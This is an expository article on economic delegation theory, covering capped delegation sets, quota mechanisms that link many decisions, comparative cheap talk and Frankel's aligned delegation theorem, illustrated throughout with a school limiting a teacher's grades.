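# Aligned delegation: restricting the decision rules of a better-informed agent with different aims

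## Delegating one decision to a biased expert

Delegation theory is the branch of economics that studies how someone who lacks information should limit the choices of someone who has it. For example, a legislature sets the range of sentences a judge may choose from, headquarters caps what a local manager may invest, and a school restricts the grades a teacher may give. The better-informed party may have different aims from the rule-maker, who cannot pay for good behaviour. Aligned delegation addresses a hard version of this problem, in which the rule-maker does not know what the other party's aims are. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2014) shows that when one person makes many decisions, some quite simple rules lead her to act as though she shared the rule-maker's aims, whichever of a broad class of aims she has. The same approach yields nothing useful for a single decision, but understanding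 why requires most of the concepts behind the larger result.

### A school and a teacher

The first example in *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011), the working paper behind that article, is grading. A school wants grades to reflect how well students have done, but only the teacher has seen the work. The school is the *principal*, the party who sets the rules and bears the consequences without observing the facts. The teacher is the *agent*, who observes the facts and chooses within the rules. One student's performance is the *state*, written θ, and the grade the teacher gives is the *action*, written a.

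The school and the teacher agree that better work deserves a higher grade, but they may disagree about how high. The *bias*, b, is the agent's preferred action minus the principal's in the same state, so a teacher who wants every grade to be a quarter of the scale higher than the school does has a bias of 1/4. A constant shift up or down is the simplest case and the usual starting point, but real teachers can have more complicated biases. Frankel notes that a teacher might fail too many students and also give too many A's.

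Most of the theory uses *quadratic loss*. The school loses (a − θ)², the squared distance between the grade given and the grade deserved, and the teacher loses (a − θ − b)². Doubling an error therefore quadruples the loss. Under quadratic loss, a school that knows nothing about a student does best to give the average deserved grade, and its expected loss is then the variance of θ.

Under *no delegation*, the school ignores the teacher and gives everyone the same grade. In the *first-best*, every grade matches the performance and the loss is zero. The *share of the surplus* is how far a rule moves the school from no delegation (0%) to the first-best (100%). The share is negative for a rule that is worse for the school than no delegation.

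This analysis leaves out bonuses and fines. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, defends the omission partly by arguing that principals who delegate often make no payments that depend on the choice. He adds that a payment tied to one visible choice can distort others that nobody monitors. For example, rewarding judges for their sentencing records might change how they rule on debatable points of law.

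### Why the principal offers a menu

In 1977, Bengt Holmström asked what a principal can do without the facts or the means to pay for them. He developed the problem in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984).

Suppose the school has the teacher fill in a long form about the student, and a published formula turns the form into a grade. A teacher who knows the formula will work out which grades it can produce, pick the one she likes best and fill in the form to match. Only the set of possible grades affects the outcome, so the school may as well announce the set and let her choose from it. Economists call this a *delegation set*, or "menu" for short. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) similarly reduce contract design to choosing a set of permitted decisions when the principal cannot commit to payments that depend on the outcome.

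A formula could also assign a lottery over grades, which a plain menu cannot do. In the standard example below, lotteries do not help.

### The standard example

Let a student's performance θ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the grade be any number. The school knows the teacher's bias b, which is positive and at most 1/2. If the school ignores the teacher, it gives everyone 1/2 and loses 1/12 on average, the variance of the uniform distribution. If it sets no limits, the teacher gives θ + b and the loss is always b². Unlimited discretion is therefore better than no delegation only when b is below about 0.29.

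This teacher errs only upwards, so the natural restriction is a cap, c. In states below c − b, the teacher gives the grade she wants. In every higher state, she gives c. From a grade of c, the school can therefore infer only that the performance lies between c − b and 1, a range whose average is (1 + c − b)/2. With only this information, the school would choose that average itself, so the best cap is equal to it. Solving c = (1 + c − b)/2 gives c = 1 − b.

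The expected loss has two parts. In states below 1 − 2b the cap does not bind and the school loses b²; these states have probability 1 − 2b, so they contribute b² − 2b³. In the remaining states the grade is 1 − b, while the performance lies anywhere from b below that grade to b above it. Integrating the squared error over this range gives (2/3)b³. The total is

b² − (4/3)b³,

and dividing the improvement on 1/12 by 1/12 gives a share of the surplus of 1 − 12b² + 16b³.

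| Bias b | Best cap | Expected loss | Share of surplus with the cap | Share with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 90% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 10% | −92% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0% | −200% |

For a mild bias the cap makes little difference, because the school gains far more from the teacher's information than it loses from her leniency. At b = 1/4 the cap doubles the school's gain from consulting her. A student who deserves 0.3 gets 0.55, while students who deserve 0.5 and 0.9 both get 0.75. At b = 1/2 the cap falls to 1/2. The teacher wants to give even the weakest student at least that much, so everyone gets 1/2 and the school gains nothing from consulting her.

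All this assumes *commitment*, meaning that the school binds itself to the menu before the teacher chooses. With b = 1/4 again, when the teacher gives 0.4, the school can infer that the student deserved 0.15 and would like to correct the grade. If it could, the teacher would foresee the correction and inflate further, and the grades would stop being informative. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, study what is possible without commitment when the informed party talks to a neutral go-between whose recommendation the decision-maker may ignore. The lowest loss that any such arrangement can achieve is b(1 − b)/3. At b = 1/4 that loss is 1/16, which means the arrangement secures a quarter of the surplus, while the binding cap secures half.

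### When a single interval is the best menu

The capped menu is an *interval*, meaning that it permits every grade up to 1 − b. Removing a narrow band of grades from the middle would only make the menu worse. Teachers who wanted a grade in the lower half of the band would move down to its bottom edge, and those who wanted one in the upper half would move up to its top edge. With uniform states these movements cancel on average, so grades would be as inflated as before but less accurate.

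Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that the capped menu is the best menu in this example, and Goltsman and colleagues proved that it remains the best even if the school can use lotteries. In their proof, they suppose that the school lowers the average grade by a small amount δ for all states from 0 up to some t. The teacher would then gain by overstating the performance, so the school has to discourage her by making the grades that follow higher reports more random. This added randomness has to persist for every state above t. The school gains (2b − δ)δt from the lower grades and loses at least (2 − t)δt from the randomness. Since 2b is at most 1 and 2 − t is more than 1, the loss is always larger.

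In other settings, the best menu may not be an interval. Holmström proved under fairly general conditions that a best menu exists, but Armstrong points out that he had no result on when it is an interval and assumed intervals from there on. Alonso and Matouschek supplied conditions for the best menu to be an interval, which hold when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Holes in the menu become useful when the agent reacts too little to the facts, a case that He, Li and colleagues (2026) single out in their review of earlier work in *Delegation without Priors*. For example, if a timid teacher gives everyone a grade near the middle, removing the middle grade forces the teacher to choose a higher or lower one.

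The continuous range of states matters too. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, kept Holmström's other assumptions but let the state take only a few equally likely, evenly spaced values. Whenever delegation is valuable in their model, the best menu has gaps. In the lower states, the agent is indifferent between the action she takes and the next one up, and she never gets her ideal action. They give the example of a jury that leans towards reaching some verdict and might settle on a lesser charge when the evidence for the serious one is unclear. The judge removes this compromise from the menu by instructing the jurors to convict only of an offence they agree took place.

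### When the principal does not know the bias

The cap at 1 − b suits a lenient teacher if the school can measure how lenient the teacher is. If the teacher is harsh, the school needs a floor instead. A school that has just hired a teacher may not know whether it needs a cap or a floor.

In an early treatment of this case, Armstrong assumes that the principal does not know the agent's tastes but has a probability distribution over them, and chooses the interval that is best on average. His example is the speed limit. A government cannot write a limit that varies with the weather, the traffic and the driver's skill, though a driver can take these into account. A limit restrains reckless drivers but also slows careful ones on an empty road. Armstrong's main result is that a principal should give more discretion to a more reliable agent, meaning one whose choices are more likely to fall close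 to what the principal would want. The more reliable agent's interval contains the less reliable agent's, and both contain the action the principal would take without advice. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, later asked when such a principal should offer different agents different terms, and found that a single cap for everyone is best if the principal's utility is concave enough.

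Both approaches need a believable distribution over agents. Frankel does without one, partly because preferences are complicated and a principal may struggle to say how likely each one is. He calls each utility function that the agent might have a *type*, and judges a rule by the principal's expected payoff when the agent is the worst of the types allowed for. The rule with the highest such payoff is *max-min optimal*. Only the agent's type is treated as a worst case, so the school still knows how student performance is distributed and averages over it.

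Under this test, how much discretion the teacher keeps depends on how large a bias the school must allow for. In the uniform example, suppose the school knows only that the bias lies between −B and B, with B at most 1/2, and permits the grades from B to 1 − B. A teacher with bias B never wants to give a grade below B, so the new floor doesn't affect her and the loss is B² − (4/3)B³, as before. By symmetry, a teacher with bias −B causes the same loss, and teachers with smaller biases cause smaller losses. No rule can guarantee a smaller loss, because the teacher's bias might be exactly B, and even a school that knew this could do no better. Not knowing the direction of the bias therefore doesn't increase the school's worst-case loss. But the range of permitted grades shrinks from both ends as B grows, and at B = 1/2 only the grade 1/2 remains.

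Beyond that point more elaborate rules do not help either. Multiply out the teacher's utility and it becomes

−(a − θ − b)² = −(a − θ)² + 2ba − (terms that do not involve a).

The first term is the school's own utility. The second is a taste for high grades if b is positive, or for low ones if b is negative, and it does not depend on the student. When b is large enough, the second term outweighs the first. Whatever procedure the school has set up, a sufficiently extreme teacher will give every student the highest average grade the procedure allows. The school then gets, in effect, a constant grade, which is no better for it than the constant grade it would have picked itself. If biases of any size are possible, the max-min optimal rule for one decision is therefore to ignore the agent. This argument does not rely on the uniform distribution.

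Giving a teacher even limited discretion can hurt the school. Suppose the school permits any grade between 1/3 and 2/3. A teacher with a bias of 2/3 or more always gives 2/3, and one with a bias of −2/3 or less always gives 1/3. In either case, the school's expected loss is 1/12 + (1/6)² = 1/9, a third more than if it had not consulted the teacher.

Bonuses would not solve the school's problem either, because the school would have to know how the teacher weighs a bonus against a grade. In Frankel's example, a righteous teacher ignores the bonus to do right by her students, while an apathetic one maximises it first and thinks about the students afterwards. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025), in *Robust Delegation*, reach the same conclusion in a model where the principal knows the agent's favourite action but not how she ranks the others. In the worst case, the agent simply maximises the payment, and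 the principal ends up worse off than with no delegation.

How much the max-min result matters depends on whether the school might face extreme teachers. A school confident that its staff are at most slightly lenient has no reason to discard their information. Even then, a single high grade may reflect a strong student or a lenient teacher, and any rule that lets a teacher reward a strong student also lets her be lenient. If she grades a whole class at once, the school also learns how she compares her students, which a constant bias does not affect.

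## Linking many decisions together

Suppose that a class has one strong student (θ = 1) and one weak student (θ = 0), and that the only grades are 1 and 0. A teacher whose bias b is above 1/2 would give a 1 to either student if she graded that student alone, so the school would learn nothing from her. If the school instead requires one 1 and one 0, and she gives the 1 to the strong student, each grade is b below what she wants and her total loss is 2b². If she swaps the grades, her loss is (1 + b)² + (1 − b)², or 2b² + 2. The swap raises her loss by 2 however large her bias is, because she wants a high grade more for the strong student than for the weak one, even though she wants it for both.

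### Rationing what people may report

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this trade-off into a general method. A group of people faces K copies of the same decision, and each person privately knows her own preferences in each copy. Preferences are drawn independently across people and copies from a known distribution over finitely many possibilities, and each person's total payoff is the sum of her payoffs from the copies. The group wants to use an efficient decision rule, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off on average and nobody worse off. With a single decision, people often have a reason to lie about their preferences, and the efficient rule then fails.

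Jackson and Sonnenschein's remedy is a quota on reports. If a preference comes up a quarter of the time, each person must report it in exactly a quarter of the copies. The mechanism then applies the efficient rule as if all the reports were true, without any payments. Robert Townsend had studied a special case in 1982, in which a person who shares risks with a partner may claim a low income only a limited number of times.

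One of their examples is a vote between two people. Each values the passing of a proposal at −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The efficient rule passes the proposal if the two values add up to more than zero and flips a coin if they cancel out. With only one proposal, every supporter would claim a 2 and every opponent a −2. The best rule that treats both voters and both outcomes alike is then an ordinary vote, with a coin flip when the two disagree. In a quarter of cases they disagree and one of them cares more. The coin flip gives the inefficient outcome in half of these cases, or one decision in eight overall.

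Now suppose that many proposals are linked and each voter must report each of the four values equally often. Against an opponent who follows this quota, a report of 2 passes the proposal with probability 7/8, and a report of 1 passes it with probability 5/8. A voter would like to report a 1 as a 2, but under the quota she must then report a 2 as a 1 on another proposal. Over the two proposals, her expected payoff is 1 × 5/8 + 2 × 7/8 = 19/8 if she reports honestly and 17/8 if she swaps the reports.

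The general proof uses the same idea. When a person's true preferences match the quota exactly, any set of lies that satisfies the quota only shuffles those preferences among the copies. The other people face the same mix of reports from her, so on average the shuffle does not affect them. If it made her better off, a rule with the shuffle built in would be better for her and no worse for anyone else, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

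Her preferences will rarely match the quota exactly, so she will have to lie in a few copies. By the law of large numbers, these forced lies are rare when K is large, and Jackson and Sonnenschein show that their share shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. They also show that a person who lies as little as possible gets close to her target payoff whatever the others do. Payoffs therefore approach the target in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing her own. The result also holds when the copies come one after another and each person uses up her allowance of reports over time, as long as people are patient enough.

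### Rules that serve the principal

Efficiency in this theorem refers to the preferences of the people who report. If the only such person is a very lenient teacher, the efficient rule gives everyone a 1, which is no use to the school. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) shows that a principal can obtain a decision rule with quotas exactly when the rule is *cyclically monotone*. This means that the agent's total payoff never rises when the actions assigned to any group of different states are passed around the group, so that each state gets another's action. "Give strong students a 1 and weak students a 0" meets this condition for a teacher with any constant bias, since swapping a strong student's grade with a weak student's always lowers her total payoff by 2.

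Ball and Kattwinkel prove that quotas bring the outcome arbitrarily close to the desired rule, as the number of decisions grows, if and only if the rule is cyclically monotone. No other way of linking the decisions, even with payments, makes more rules achievable. A principal could also achieve the rule in a single decision, by attaching a payment to each report, if and only if it is cyclically monotone. A quota can therefore replace payments when there are many decisions, but the school then needs to know how often each state occurs.

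### Ranking without commitment

A quota only works if the principal commits to it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, studied what an expert can communicate to a listener who has made no commitment, using messages that nobody can verify and that don't directly affect payoffs. With one case, uniform states and quadratic loss, an expert whose bias exceeds 1/4 cannot credibly communicate anything. But if there are several similar cases, she can credibly rank them, even if she wants the highest action in every one.

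The argument relies on a complementarity condition called *supermodularity*: the gain from replacing a lower action with a higher one must not shrink as the state rises. This has to hold for both parties. For the listener, it ensures that he responds to a higher rank with an action at least as high. For the expert, it means that

u(low state, low action) + u(high state, high action) ≥ u(low state, high action) + u(high state, low action),

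so she cannot gain by exchanging the ranks of two cases. She can do no better than to put the lowest case last, then the next lowest just above it, and so on up the list. Without the condition, the ranking can lose its meaning. Suppose that a professor gains most from placing her weakest students, while employers want the strongest. She would turn her list upside down. If employers learned to read it that way, she would turn it round again.

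The cases must also be similar in advance, in how likely each state is and in how much each party cares about each case. A listener has reason to doubt a professor who ranks her favourite student first. Some asymmetry is tolerable. For two students with uniformly distributed states and a bias of 1/2, Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that some comparison remains credible as long as the professor cares less than three times as much about one student as about the other. With a bias of 1, the limit falls to 5/3 times as much.

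A ranking can convey much even in a small class. With N students and independent, uniform states, the listener's best estimate for the student ranked j-th from the bottom is j/(N + 1). His expected loss per student is 1/(6(N + 1)), so his share of the surplus is (N − 1)/(N + 1). That is a third for two students, half for three and 94% for thirty. Three students are enough to match the best cap on a single grade for a teacher with a known bias of 1/4, and the listener need not know the bias or commit to anything. As N grows, the share approaches 100%. This limit depends on independence, because if all the students have had the same excellent preparation, a ranking does not show how good the class is as a whole.

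The expert may prefer to give less than a full ranking. In another of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, an employer hires only students whose expected quality is above 3/5, and a professor wants them all to get jobs. Quality is uniform between 0 and 1, so without a ranking each student's expected quality is 1/2 and the employer hires nobody. A full ranking of three students gives expected qualities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and only the best student gets a job. If the professor instead names the top two without saying which is better, each has an expected quality of 5/8 and the employer hires both. Either form of ranking can be an equilibrium, so the employer cannot count on getting a full one. A principal who can commit to a response is never worse off than an employer who cannot, since he can always promise to respond as that employer would.

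### How many decisions are enough

Jackson and Sonnenschein originally stated that their mechanism has an equilibrium in which people lie as seldom as the quota permits. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) correct this claim in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, using a counterexample with three decisions that can be translated into grades. A teacher must give one A, one B and one C, but two of her students deserve an A and the other deserves a B. She could meet the quota with only one wrong grade by giving one of the A students the C. But if the grades are one point apart and she has quadratic loss with a constant bias, she prefers to give that student the B and give the C to the student who deserved the B, which makes two grades wrong. The school also prefers this, because its loss is 2 instead of 4.

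One lie can therefore lead to others, but the chain has a limited length, because if it returned to an earlier state, the agent could tell the truth about every case in the loop without losing anything. Ball and colleagues show that, with m possible states, an agent may lie up to m − 1 times as often as the quota requires. These lies still become a negligible share of the decisions as K grows, so the 2007 theorem holds with this looser bound in place of the original.

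Ball and Kattwinkel turn this reasoning into a guarantee for any number of decisions. Let d be the smallest share of cases whose states would have to change for the class to fit the quota. For a cyclically monotone rule, the share of wrong decisions is at most (m − 1)d, and no other way of linking the decisions can guarantee a smaller multiple of d. If the quota matches the true frequencies, the expected share of wrong decisions from a single agent is at most

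(m − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K).

For a grading curve, m can be the number of grades, even if the underlying scores are much finer. The table compares this bound with the exact average for two grades when students are equally likely to be strong or weak.

| Students | Two grades: average share wrong | Two grades: upper bound | Five grades: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 35% | none |
| 10 | 12% | 16% | none |
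| 30 | 7% | 9% | 73% |
| 100 | 4% | 5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 13% |

With two grades, the quota does well in a class of ordinary size. With five, the guarantee is weak until the class is very large, because the number of students needed to keep the same bound is proportional to (m − 1)³. But the bound holds even for the least favourable preferences and counts a grade that is off by one step as fully wrong, so a typical class may do much better.

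### When the quota is wrong

More decisions do not help if the principal has misjudged how often each state occurs. If the school requires half of the grades to be 1s when 60% of its students are strong, about a tenth of the students will get the wrong grade however large the class is. More generally, Ball and Kattwinkel show that if the estimated frequencies differ from the true ones by d, the share of wrong decisions in the limit is at most (m − 1)d. One of their examples is a regulator who limits how often doctors may prescribe opioids but can only estimate how many patients need them.

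The school might try to protect itself by allowing between 50% and 60% of the grades to be 1s, but a lenient teacher would then give 60%, whether or not the students deserved it. The school could instead ask her about some students whose grades do not depend on her answers, and use those answers to set the quota for the rest. She would then exaggerate about the first group to get a more generous quota for the second. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no mechanism without payments, including these, can come arbitrarily close to the principal's rule for every distribution near the estimate, unless that rule already gives the agent her favourite available action in every state. Payments avoid this difficulty when the principal knows the agent's values. For example, if a manager charges the right price for a resource, employees will take it only for the projects that need it, however many there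 are.

### Whether anything does better

Neither of the 2007 articles showed that its rules are the best available. Zachary Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* (2010) gave a better rule for one case, in which a buyer and a seller trade many identical items at once. The rule refines the reports they may make, so the losses shrink exponentially as the number of items grows, far faster than 1/√K.

With many decisions, a simple quota leaves little room for improvement because the outcome is already close to ideal. With only a few, the room for improvement might be considerable. In a class of two, a quota of one 1 and one 0 gets a quarter of the grades wrong on average, and the 2007 results do not exclude a rule that makes fewer mistakes. Frankel studied whether better rules exist when the principal does not know the agent's utility function, and found conditions under which no rule offers a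 better worst-case payoff than rankings and quotas, even for a few decisions.

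## The aligned delegation theorem

### The model

Frankel considers N decisions of the same kind, such as the grades of N students. The agent observes a state θᵢ for each decision i. Action aᵢ then gives the principal a payoff of U_P(aᵢ|θᵢ) and the agent U_A(aᵢ|θᵢ), and each player's total payoff is the sum over all N decisions. The agent has the same utility function for every decision, so she may be lenient, harsh or biased in some other way, but she doesn't favour particular students.

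The principal knows his own utility function and the joint distribution of the states. He knows only that the agent's utility function, U_A, belongs to some set, and he has no opinion about which functions in the set are more likely. He cannot pay the agent, and she cannot refuse to take part. Only her reports can affect the actions, so a school cannot check a teacher's grades against an outside exam, and a firm cannot change a manager's powers after seeing which investments paid off.

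The agent may send one message before she sees the states and another afterwards. The mechanism turns these messages into actions or lotteries over actions. Menus, questionnaires and offers of different rules to different types of agent all fit this form. Any arrangement that relies only on the agent's reports leads to the same outcomes as some mechanism of this form, so no such arrangement can do better than the best of these mechanisms.

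The principal looks for the mechanism D that solves

max over D of [ min over U_A of E Σ U_P(aᵢ|θᵢ) ],

where the agent responds to D in the way that suits her best. Frankel describes the inner step as the move of a "devil". The principal announces the rules, the devil reads them and picks the type of agent that is worst for him, and only then does chance settle the states. If an agent has several equally good responses, Frankel assumes that she chooses the one the principal prefers.

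### What alignment means

A strategy is a plan for what to report in every possible set of states. A mechanism is *aligned delegation* if one strategy is optimal for every type of agent in the set and would also be optimal for an agent with utility function U_P. In symbols, a single σ* belongs to Σ*(U) for every possible type U and for U = U_P, where Σ*(U) is the set of optimal strategies for an agent with utility U.

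The types can still disagree about how good the outcome is. When a class of two must get one 1 and one 0, a lenient teacher dislikes giving the 0 and a harsh one dislikes giving the 1, but both give the 1 to the stronger student. A rule that ignores the agent is also aligned, since agents with no choice to make cannot behave differently. Such rules are the only aligned ones when there is one decision and no limit on the agent's bias, but with several decisions an aligned rule can use much of what the agent knows.

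Some later papers use "aligned" in another sense. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022), for example, calls an agent aligned if he shares the principal's beliefs about the state.

### Fixing how much of each action the agent uses

Frankel's theorem concerns *probability assignment mechanisms*. The school decides how much of each grade the class will get in total, and the teacher decides who gets it. She may split a grade between students by giving them lotteries. For a class of two, the school might set a total of one and a half 1s and half a 0. The teacher could then give the first student a 1 for certain and toss a coin between 1 and 0 for the second, or give each of them a 1 with probability 3/4, but she could not give both a 1 for certain.

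Formally, the total is a measure μ, which attaches an amount to every set of actions and comes to N over all of them. The agent reports a probability distribution mᵢ for each decision, subject to

m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N = μ,

and chance draws each action from its distribution. The measure can also cover a continuous range. In Frankel's own two-decision example, μ spreads a total of 2 evenly over the grades from 0 to 1. A teacher who wants the better student to do better gives him a random grade from the upper half of the range and gives the other student one from the lower half.

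If μ consists of whole units, such as one 1 and one 0, the rule is a quota and the teacher doesn't need lotteries. Lotteries are used mainly in the proof, because they allow a fixed measure to match the outcome of any mechanism, including a random one.

### When every type plays alike

The theorem places two conditions on the set of types. One is alignment under probability assignment, which requires every type to allocate any μ the principal fixes as the principal would. This holds if the principal and every type satisfy supermodularity, the condition that makes Chakraborty and Harbaugh's rankings credible. The proof uses the same exchange of a low action for a high one, applied to portions of probability.

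It also holds for an agent who shares the principal's aims but has private feelings about the actions. Suppose that U_A(a|θ) = U_P(a|θ) + c(a), where c can be any function of the action alone. A teacher might share the school's standards but dread the complaints that follow a low grade. A manager might want the firm to pick profitable projects and also enjoy running large ones. Under a fixed measure,

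Σ U_A(aᵢ|θᵢ) = Σ U_P(aᵢ|θᵢ) + Σ c(aᵢ), and

the expected value of Σ c(aᵢ) is ∫ c(a) dμ(a).

The integral does not depend on which decision gets which action, so the agent can raise her own payoff only by raising the principal's. Frankel calls these preferences altruistic with private costs. The lenient teacher's constant bias is the special case c(a) = 2ba.

These agents remain aligned even if the principal does not want higher actions in higher states. For example, a hospital may want to give the most intensive treatment to moderately ill patients, because mild cases do not need it and the most severe would not benefit. A doctor who agrees but dislikes long procedures will still allocate a fixed supply of treatments as the hospital would. But in such cases the best rule may not reduce to a simple ranking or quota.

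The private cost must not depend on the state. A teacher who finds it hardest to disappoint her weakest students has a cost that depends on the state, and if that cost is large enough, she will give those students the high grades.

### Extreme types

The other condition, *richness*, requires the set to include some agents whose feelings about the overall mix of actions outweigh everything they care about in individual cases. A simple example is

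U_A(a|θ) = U_P(a|θ) − (a − λ)⁴,

with λ very large. Multiplied out, the last term is

−λ⁴ + 4λ³a − 6λ²a² + 4λa³ − a⁴.

The agent cannot affect −λ⁴, and 4λ³a has by far the largest coefficient of the remaining terms, so she first makes the sum of the actions as large as she can. Among the ways of doing that, she chooses those with the smallest sum of squares, and then those with the largest sum of cubes. She considers the states only after that. With a higher even power in place of 4, she has a longer list of priorities. As the power and λ both increase, the states lose all influence over the mix of actions.

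Such an agent can remove the benefit of a rule that looks safe. Suppose that each of two students is equally likely to be strong (1) or weak (0), independently of the other, and that the school has quadratic loss. If the school ignores the teacher and gives both students 1/2, its expected loss for the pair is 1/2. It could instead let her either give both students 1/2 or give one student 1 and the other 0. The grades always add up to 1, so she cannot inflate them. A teacher with a constant bias gives 1/2s to equal students, and when the students differ she gives the strong one 1 and the weak one 0. The school's expected loss falls to 1/4. The extreme type, however, gives 1/2s to every pair, because two 1/2s have a smaller sum of squares than a 1 and a 0, and the expected loss is 1/2 again.

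Frankel's full definition covers extreme types with the opposite tastes and lets the state-dependent part of utility grow with λ, up to a limit. The set of all supermodular utilities is rich, and so is the set of those concave in the action. Agents with private costs form a rich set if c can be any increasing function. A set of only constant biases is not rich, however large the biases, because these agents differ from the principal only in the sum of the actions they want, so budgets, which fix only that sum, can do better.

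### The proof

Under any mechanism D, the agent can send the messages she would have sent in other states, so any mix of actions she can produce for one class of students is also available to her for every other class. An extreme type ranks the mixes by the sum of their actions, then by the sum of squares, and so on, regardless of the states. An agent of this type therefore produces the same mix whatever she observes, and uses her information only to choose among the messages that lead to it.

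To make this precise, Frankel takes a sequence of increasingly extreme types. The sums of their actions, of the squares of those actions and of each higher power converge to values that do not depend on the states. On a bounded range of actions, these values determine the whole measure, μ_D.

Now suppose that the principal drops D, fixes μ_D and lets the agent allocate it. The extreme type can still do what she did under D. By alignment, her favourite allocation of μ_D is also the principal's favourite, so he is at least as well off as he was when she faced D.

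Every other type allocates μ_D in the same way, which leaves the devil with nothing to choose. The principal can go further and pick the measure μ* that is best given his own utility function and the distribution of states. Altogether,

worst case under D ≤ payoff under D with the extreme types ≤ payoff from fixing μ_D ≤ payoff from fixing μ*.

The principal gets the last of these payoffs from every agent type, including the worst. Since D could be any mechanism, the best fixed measure is max-min optimal.

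In the class of two, the extreme type gives both students 1/2 under the looser rule, so μ_D puts its total of 2 on the grade 1/2. The school can improve on this by fixing one grade of 1/4 and one of 3/4, the average performances of the weaker and the stronger student. Its expected loss is then 3/8 with every supermodular teacher, or a quarter of the surplus. By the theorem, no rule guarantees the school a better result.

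The results on linking need a large number of decisions, but this argument works with as few as two students and for any joint distribution of their performances. If the students always perform alike, the best fixed measure may be no better than ignoring the teacher, but no other rule has a better worst case.

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, show that the theorem belongs to a wider family. Their designer has a probability distribution for part of an agent's private information but not for the rest, and they ask when she loses nothing by ignoring the rest. It is enough to find worst-case types such that the best rule against them leads all the other types to act in the same way. In Frankel's problem these are the extreme types, which exist only as a limit. A principal who knew that he faced them could still do no better than to fix the measure, so the devil gains nothing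 from moving second. (The main result is Theorem 1 in the 2011 working paper, but the 2014 article has a different numbering: Zhang and Zhou cite its Corollary 1, and the working paper has no corollaries.)

Ignoring what one cannot put a probability on can do harm. In one of Zhang and Zhou's examples, a seller knows only that a buyer's value for a good, somewhere between 0 and 1, is as likely to lie between 0.4 and 0.7 as outside that range. A price of 0.4 guarantees an average revenue of 0.2, because everyone in the middle range will pay it. But if the seller has to treat all buyers in the middle range alike, and all those outside it alike, she can do no better than give the good away, because buyers can lie about their group and some of those outside the range value the good at nothing. Under Frankel's conditions, by contrast, the principal gains nothing in the worst case by finding out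 the agent's type.

### Is the worst case the right test?

Few schools expect to meet a teacher who wants to give high grades without limit. Frankel concedes that he did not define richness with realistic agents in mind, but he replies that the extreme types belong to larger sets that make economic sense, such as the set of all utilities for which better work deserves a higher grade. A principal who knows only that the agent's utility is in such a set cannot rule out the extreme types.

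In the class of two, a much milder teacher does the same damage, since with the utility function above, any λ greater than about 0.85 makes her give every pair 1/2s. But if a school can rule out teachers who dislike making distinctions, and those who like making too many, it has no reason to accept a loss of 3/8 when the looser rule's loss is 1/4. Fixing 1/4 and 3/4 guarantees a loss of 3/8 with mild and extreme teachers alike, so the extreme types matter only for the claim that no other rule has a better worst case.

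The alternative is to put a probability on each type, as Armstrong does, and maximise the average payoff. Frankel argues that the standard methods would not help even a principal who could state these probabilities, because they assume payments and an agent whose private information is a single number at each stage. Later work has made some progress with several decisions at once. For example, *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) can help a principal decide how to link a small number of decisions.

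The difficulty of the calculation does not show that the max-min rule is a good substitute. Under the looser rule, the school's expected loss is 1/4 with a well-behaved teacher and at most 1/2 with any other supermodular one. If a fraction q of teachers are as bad as possible and the rest are well-behaved, the average loss is 1/4 + q/4, which is less than 3/8 when q is below one half. A school may be confident that most teachers would not misuse the rule even if it cannot fully describe its beliefs about them. The theorem also leaves open whether some other rule has the same guarantee and does better with milder types.

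Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, suggests a less literal reading of such results. Writing about a similar theorem on pay, he proposes that the worst-case criterion may describe a useful property of a simple contract, that it guarantees something even with very little information. This could help explain why the contract is common even if nobody who uses it is solving a max-min problem. On this reading, Frankel's theorem identifies what is special about grading curves, and a principal with better information can still use something else.

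Trust in the guarantee also depends on whether it survives small errors in the assumptions. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) show in *Robust Robustness* that the guarantees of many max-min optimal mechanisms fail under probability distributions very close to the ones the designer allowed for. Under a fixed measure, a small mistake about the students changes the expected loss only slightly, and the teacher still allocates the grades as the school would.

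A small mistake about the teacher can matter much more. An apathetic teacher, who does not care which student gets which grade, counts as supermodular, and she ranks the students honestly only because Frankel assumes that she breaks ties in the principal's favor. If she bears even a slight grudge against strong students, she will reverse the order. In the class of two, the school's expected loss then rises from 3/8 to 7/8, while the loss from ignoring her is 1/2. Fixing the two grades is still better on average than ignoring the teachers if fewer than a quarter of them behave like this.

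The results also depend on what the principal doesn't know. Frankel's principal knows the distribution of the states but not the agent's preferences, like a school with years of exam results and a new teacher. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the principal knows the agent's preferences but plans for the worst joint distribution of the states. Under the paper's symmetry conditions, she gains nothing by linking decisions. Alonso and colleagues find that when the principal knows the agent's favourite action, uncertainty about the rest of the agent's preferences can even justify more discretion.

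Frankel's theorem assumes that there are no payments, and he argues separately that money would not help. In his example of the righteous and the apathetic teacher, the school knows no more about how its teachers respond to pay than about their views on grades. An employer that has paid bonuses for years may know quite well how its staff respond to them, and Frankel does not consider how much a principal could gain from that knowledge.

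## Rankings and quotas

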